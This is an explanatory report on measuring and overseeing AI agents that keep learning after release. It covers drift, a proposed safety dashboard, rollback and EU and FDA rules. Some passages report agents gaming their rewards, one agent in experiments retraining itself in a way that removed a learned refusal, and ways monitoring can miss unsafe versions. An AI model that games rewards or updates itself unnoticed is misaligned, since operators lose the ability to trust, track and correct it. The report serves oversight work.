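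The agent had access to the weights, training tools and the means of deployment. Agents were less likely to choose retraining when the application's own code offered a clear fix, and even capable models did not reliably complete the whole update. In further demonstrations, this kind of retraining removed a refusal the model had learned and taught it sensitive information that it could later repeat. These laboratory results do not show how often this happens in practice. But an operator who relies on a list of planned releases to know when the policy changed would find no entry for such an update.

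### Drift, reward gaming and the question of cycles

These cases are good evidence that policies drift and that models learn to game their rewards. GPT-4o's behaviour changed in a single step, and OpenAI then reversed the change, so that case is not an example of cycling.

Sustained cycling does not appear in any of these accounts, although Cursor's loop has some of the conditions for it. When Composer finds a flaw in the reward, the developers fix it, and the model then adapts to the new reward. This resembles the penalty that rises after each breach of a safety limit, except that engineers make the change instead of a formula. In a cycle, Composer would return to an earlier behaviour after a fix. The two evasions that Jackson and colleagues describe differed from each other, so they look more like a succession of new exploits.

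Delay could make swings more likely. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, the penalty lagged behind the breaches, and costs oscillated. Cassano expects that Cursor will have to wait longer between updates as Composer takes on longer tasks, because feedback will arrive later. It is unclear whether this would cause oscillation in a language model, since the robots' penalty followed a fixed rule, whereas engineers can anticipate a problem.

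The lack of reported cycles is also weaker evidence than the reports of drift, because companies write about problems that someone noticed, and a regular cycle is easier to miss in an average than a steady drift. If Composer's behaviour repeated every ten checkpoints, a cycle would last about 50 hours, and a seven-day mean would retain about 9% of the swing.

Tschisgale and Wulff reported cycles in GPT-4o, and Musolff found cycles in online prices. Neither set of cycles came from a system known to be learning, so they don't settle the question.

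To detect a cycle in a language model that keeps learning, developers would need to run the same tests on every checkpoint, over a period long enough to include several repetitions of the cycle. Cursor's engineers already evaluate each checkpoint to decide whether to deploy it. Comparing those results in order would also show whether the model keeps returning to earlier behaviour.

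## What a safety dashboard for a learning agent should report

A dashboard should report whether a learning agent is safe today and whether it has kept to its limits since release. No single figure can show both, so the dashboard needs several, each with its own alarm level.

The examples below use an invented office agent that takes 2,000 actions each working day, or 10,000 a week. Its operator installs a newly trained version every Monday and allows at most 1% of each version's actions to be unsafe. A checker judges every action immediately and without error. Real checkers are slower and make mistakes, so real margins of error would be wider.

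### Six figures

The most urgent figure is the share of unsafe actions by the current version since its release, shown with the sample size. If a new version's true rate is 1.4%, a typical first day of 2,000 actions includes 28 unsafe ones. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.9% to 2.0%, so the version might still be within its limit. After a second such day, the interval narrows to 1.06% to 1.8%, which excludes the limit. An interval that stays valid under daily checks would take a little longer to exclude it. The operator should also show how often the agent acted, asked a question or declined, because Cursor's Composer improved its score on edits partly by making fewer of them.

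The dashboard should also report how far the agent's current policy is from the reference policy, the version that someone evaluated and approved. The operator runs the same fixed tests on both and reports the share they handle differently. Running the reference policy twice gives a baseline. If those two runs differ on 1.5% of the tests, a reading of 2% means the agent has hardly moved. A large distance can trigger an alarm before the agent harms anyone.

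The third figure is strong regret counted in actions, so cautious versions do not offset breaches. A version with 140 unsafe actions in 10,000 is 40 over the limit and adds 40 to the total, while a version with 20 adds nothing. Chance inflates the total, because an agent exactly at the limit will exceed it by luck in about half of weeks. Over four weeks, the total would reach about 16 excess actions. If the operator updated the agent daily, it would reach about 36 over the same period, because each smaller sample is noisier. The alarm level therefore has to rise with the number of versions.

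The worst recent window shows the agent's worst conduct over any recent period of a chosen length. That length should match how long bad conduct takes to cause harm. If the operator's staff can cope with a bad day but not a bad week, the window should be a week. It should also slide from day to day instead of following the calendar. Suppose the agent runs only on weekdays, and its rate is 1.4% from a Wednesday to the following Tuesday and 0.2% on other days. The two calendar weeks average 0.92% and 0.68%, both within the limit, while the sliding window reaches 1.4%.

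The dashboard should show averages over several window lengths side by side. If the average over the shortest window is the highest, the rate has probably risen recently. The lengths should not all be multiples of the shortest, because if the shortest window covers a whole number of cycles in the agent's behaviour, the others will too, and none of the averages will show the cycle.

The last figure is the all-time total, as a count and as a share. It reacts slowly, but it is the only one of the six that covers everything the agent has done.

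### One month on the dashboard

Suppose the agent has already run for 40 weeks, and 3,200 of its 400,000 actions were unsafe, or 0.80%. Over the next four weeks, its versions take 140, 20, 140 and 20 unsafe actions. The all-time mean at the end of each week is 0.81%, 0.80%, 0.81% and 0.80%. On the fourth Friday, the dashboard looks like this.

| Figure | Reading | Alarm level | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
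| Version now running | 0.20% of 10,000 actions (interval 0.12% to 0.31%) | Interval wholly above 1% | No |
| Distance from the reference policy | 2% of tests | 5% | No |
| Breaches without offsetting, four weeks | 80 actions | Over 40 | Yes |
| Worst week in the last four | 1.40% | 1.3% | Yes |
| Last one, three and four weeks | 0.20%, 0.60%, 0.80% | Any above 1% | No |
| All-time total | 3,520 of 440,000 (0.80%) | 1% | No |

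With these alarm levels, an agent that stayed exactly at its limit would have less than a 5% chance of setting off either of the two alarms in a given four-week period.

A spot check that Friday would have been as reassuring as the long average, because the version running then was the safest kind the agent produces. The top row would also have raised an alarm in the first and third weeks, but only someone checking it during those weeks would have seen it, whereas the two rows with alarms keep a record of them.

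An operator would normally respond to an alarm by restoring an earlier version, but here the current version is safe and the next one probably won't be. It is better to keep the current version and cancel Monday's update. Someone can then run the fixed tests on all four versions to see whether the third closely resembles the first.

### When the average is the right figure

If each unsafe action costs $50 to fix, the agent's unsafe actions have cost $176,000 since its release, regardless of the order in which they happened. Compensation, insurance and decisions about whether the agent is worth running depend on this kind of total.

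A total is also the right measure for a limit on exposure over a fixed period. An operator might let the agent open up to 100,000 customer records a month because a leak of more than that would be too serious. A busy week then matters only if it pushes the monthly total over the limit.

The long-run mean is the right forecast for an operator who has stopped learning in the agent and deployed the mixture of its past versions. If the office agent drew one of its 44 versions at random for each action, its expected rate of unsafe actions would be 0.80% every week, provided its tasks stayed the same. It would take about 80 unsafe actions a week, give or take 9, and would almost never take 140.

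Some failures are too rare to measure for each version. Suppose the agent has deleted a customer's files three times in 440,000 actions across 44 versions. Pooling all the versions gives an average rate between 0.14 and 2.0 per 100,000 actions, with 95% confidence. The current version has deleted none in 10,000 actions, so its own rate is probably below 30 per 100,000. The pooled estimate is far more precise, but the operator should label it as an average over all 44 versions. Near misses, such as deletions that a filter blocked, may be frequent enough to compare between versions.

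### Update records, release tests and rollback

The operator can produce these figures only if every logged action carries the identifier of the version that took it. Each identifier should link to a record of everything that shapes the policy, including the weights, instructions, tools, memory and settings. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving the tool list, memory and attached rules at set intervals. It argues that unless an operator can replay these states, it cannot tell a real shift in behaviour from random variation.

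To catch unplanned updates like those in Irregular's experiments, the operator can compute a digital fingerprint of the loaded weights and compare it with the record. Any change to the weights alters the fingerprint.

Before release, each candidate should go through the same tests as the reference policy and the versions approved since, for the reasons shown in Feng and colleagues' simulations. Many operators then give a new version a small share of requests first. This reduces the harm done while the operator responds to the evidence, but not the harm done while the evidence accumulates. If the new version's true rate of unsafe actions is 1.4%, the operator needs about 4,000 of its actions to establish that it breaks the limit. About 56 of them will be unsafe, whether they take two days at full release or 40 days at a 5% share. If the operator needs three more days to judge the evidence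 and act, the version takes another 6,000 actions at full release but only 300 at a 5% share.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint undoes changes to the weights, but it doesn't recall emails the agent has sent, and it leaves the agent's memory as it was unless the operator restores that too. What the agent learns next also depends on the state of the training process. In the six-round penalty cycle described earlier, the agent has the same policy after rounds 3 and 6, exactly at its 1% limit. After round 3 the penalty is 2 and the next update takes the agent to 0%, but after round 6 the penalty is zero and the next update takes it to 2%. An operator should therefore save the training state with the weights, and pause learning after a rollback until someone has found the cause of the problem.

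Some events, such as a change of underlying model or access to a new tool, should trigger a new evaluation whatever the dashboard shows. Evaluations can also have an expiry date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls for reports to state a "validity horizon", which can be set from the distance figure. If the distance starts at its baseline of 1.5%, grows by half a percentage point a week and may not exceed 5%, the evaluation expires after seven weeks. An expiry date cannot replace the other rows, because a cycling agent could break its limits well before then while its distance stayed small.

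### The Oxford proposals

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested four policy responses to models that learn during use, but did not describe any of them as fully developed.

Drift bounds would make the second row of the dashboard legally enforceable by limiting how far the current version can move from the approved one. An agent could still cycle within those bounds.

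Mandatory update logs would record what the model learns from deployment over time. They are meant to help investigators after a continually learning model causes harm. The fault may lie in the model's original training, in what it learned from users, or in a combination of the two, and without a log nobody can tell which.

Compartmentalisation would keep the parts of a model that encode safe behaviour apart from the parts that learn, so that the approved version of the former stays in service. Present models have no such division, since the same weights hold both skills and safety training. A common technique called low-rank adaptation comes closest. It freezes the original weights $W$ and trains a small addition $BA$, so that a layer computes

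$$(W+BA)\,x .$$

Because $BA$ is stored separately from $W$, deleting it restores the approved model exactly, which makes rollback easy. But while $BA$ is in place, the output depends on $W + BA$, so $BA$ can override a refusal that $W$ alone would have produced. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* cites evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

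Continuous certification would replace one-time approval with ongoing monitoring and let regulators see the model's behaviour in real time. It is the only one of the four in which an outside body would routinely examine the current version. Auditors would need lasting access to the training data, updates and weights, which is a much closer relationship than regulators have with developers now.

### Cost, false alarms and learning from the tests

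Chan objects that current evaluations, which include benchmarks, attacks by expert testers and detailed reports, take too many resources to repeat continually. The sample sizes alone support this. In the earlier example, the 0.1-point margin requires 122,000 episodes per version, which is twelve weeks of the office agent's work, but each version is used for only one week.

Some checks need fewer resources. Chan suggests classifiers that screen behaviour during use, including probes, which read a model's internal activity and perform about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute. Another option is metamorphic testing, which checks how a model's answers relate to each other rather than whether each one is correct. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws change.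 Chan adds that nobody had yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they are probably insufficient.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also hopes to check the mechanisms inside the model. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could confirm after every batch of updates that those features were still present. But current methods for finding such features assume a model that stays fixed. Probes have the same weakness, because learning can change the internal activity they were built to read.

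Checking more often also produces more false alarms. At Cursor's pace of about 144 versions in 30 days, a 1% chance of a false alarm per check means one or two false alarms a month for every row of the dashboard. If each one stops the service, staff will soon be tempted to loosen the thresholds.

Requiring a second, independent sample to confirm each alarm reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. If the first test has a 1% false-alarm rate and the second has a 5% rate, the combined rate is 0.05%. But if each test detects a real change 80% of the time, the two together detect it only 64% of the time. A sensible compromise is to delay the next update after the first alarm, which does little harm, and to roll back only if the second sample confirms the alarm.

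The objection that a model will learn from its own tests is harder to answer. Chan considers the risk greatest when the feedback is implicit, because the evaluation can then become part of the learning signal without anyone intending it. An operator can keep test transcripts out of the training data and hold some tests back, but selection can still let an unsafe checkpoint through. If an unsafe checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developer keeps submitting new checkpoints that are equally unsafe, the chance that at least one passes exceeds half after 14 attempts, even though no checkpoint has learned anything about the test. The record of updates should therefore include the candidates that failed, since a pass on the fourteenth attempt is much weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first.

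### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's main rules on learning systems cover only those it classes as high-risk. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, and say that an ordinary coding agent mainly faces transparency duties.

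| Rule | Duty for a system that keeps learning | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Assess the system against the Act's requirements, and again after a substantial modification | The approved version |
| Changes determined in advance (Article 43 and Annex IV) | Describe planned changes and how the system will stay compliant | The approved version and the plan for later ones |
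| Consistency and feedback loops (Article 15) | Perform consistently over the lifecycle and limit the effect of biased outputs on later inputs | The system's design and every later version |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | A record over time |

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires a new assessment after any such change. It exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, so the "approved" version often has no outside approval.

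So how much a system may learn depends on how broadly the provider wrote its plan. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, calls the breadth of the plan a strategic choice. Learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but the paper finds the line between a routine update and a substantial modification unclear. One example is a recruitment tool retrained on each year's applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines.

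Like any fixed baseline, the plan allows an agent's behaviour to cycle. Article 15 may be stricter. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust and, in the wording on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page, to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". On a natural reading, an agent whose accuracy swings from week to week fails this test even if its average equals the level its provider declared. But the article doesn't specify a period for measuring consistency, so a provider could argue for a long one.

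The same article requires developers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce feedback loops, in which possibly biased outputs influence later inputs. A clear example is a recruitment agent that learns from the careers of people it recommended but never sees how rejected applicants would have done. The wording fits the loop between an agent and its safety penalty less well, because that loop can cause breaches without any biased output.

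Monitoring under Article 72 comes closest to the dashboard described here. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must gather data that let them evaluate "continuous compliance" and, where relevant, analyse how their system interacts with others. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to watch patients afterwards, with alert thresholds that depend on the first system's estimates. An update improves the first system and stays within its declared plan, but the second may now perform worse even though nobody changed it. If the first system's provider monitored only that system's accuracy, it would record an improvement.

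The law doesn't specify which averages or windows to use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for monitoring plans, where it could reasonably ask for results for each version of an agent.

Most of this is not yet in force. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The postponement does not mention Articles 43 and 72, but both work by reference to those requirements, so they have little practical effect before the same dates.

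The rules apply to systems already on the market by then only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether a long series of small weight updates to an agent that keeps learning would ever amount to such a change.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift, because its provider cannot show that it still behaves as it did when assessed. In April 2026 they called this the current legal position, which is out of date since the postponement, but their reading of the requirements still holds. Part of their evidence is weaker than they suggest, because they describe Rath's work on agent drift as empirical when it is a simulation.

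The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, such as trying new versions on real users. There is a regulated way to run such tests on high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models or lower-risk systems. It warns that a strict reading could burden ordinary A/B tests, while a loose reading could undermine the Act.

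### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for AI in medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes planned changes when it applies for authorisation and can then make them without a new application for each one. As with the EU's exemption, the regulator examines the original version and the plan, and the manufacturer is responsible for showing that later versions follow the plan.

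The American rules on records over time are less settled. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA's guidance on change control plans is final, but its guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life is still a draft. The paper also found little research on how to produce such records for agents. Of the 262 papers it reviewed on validating agents, 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether results stay valid over time.
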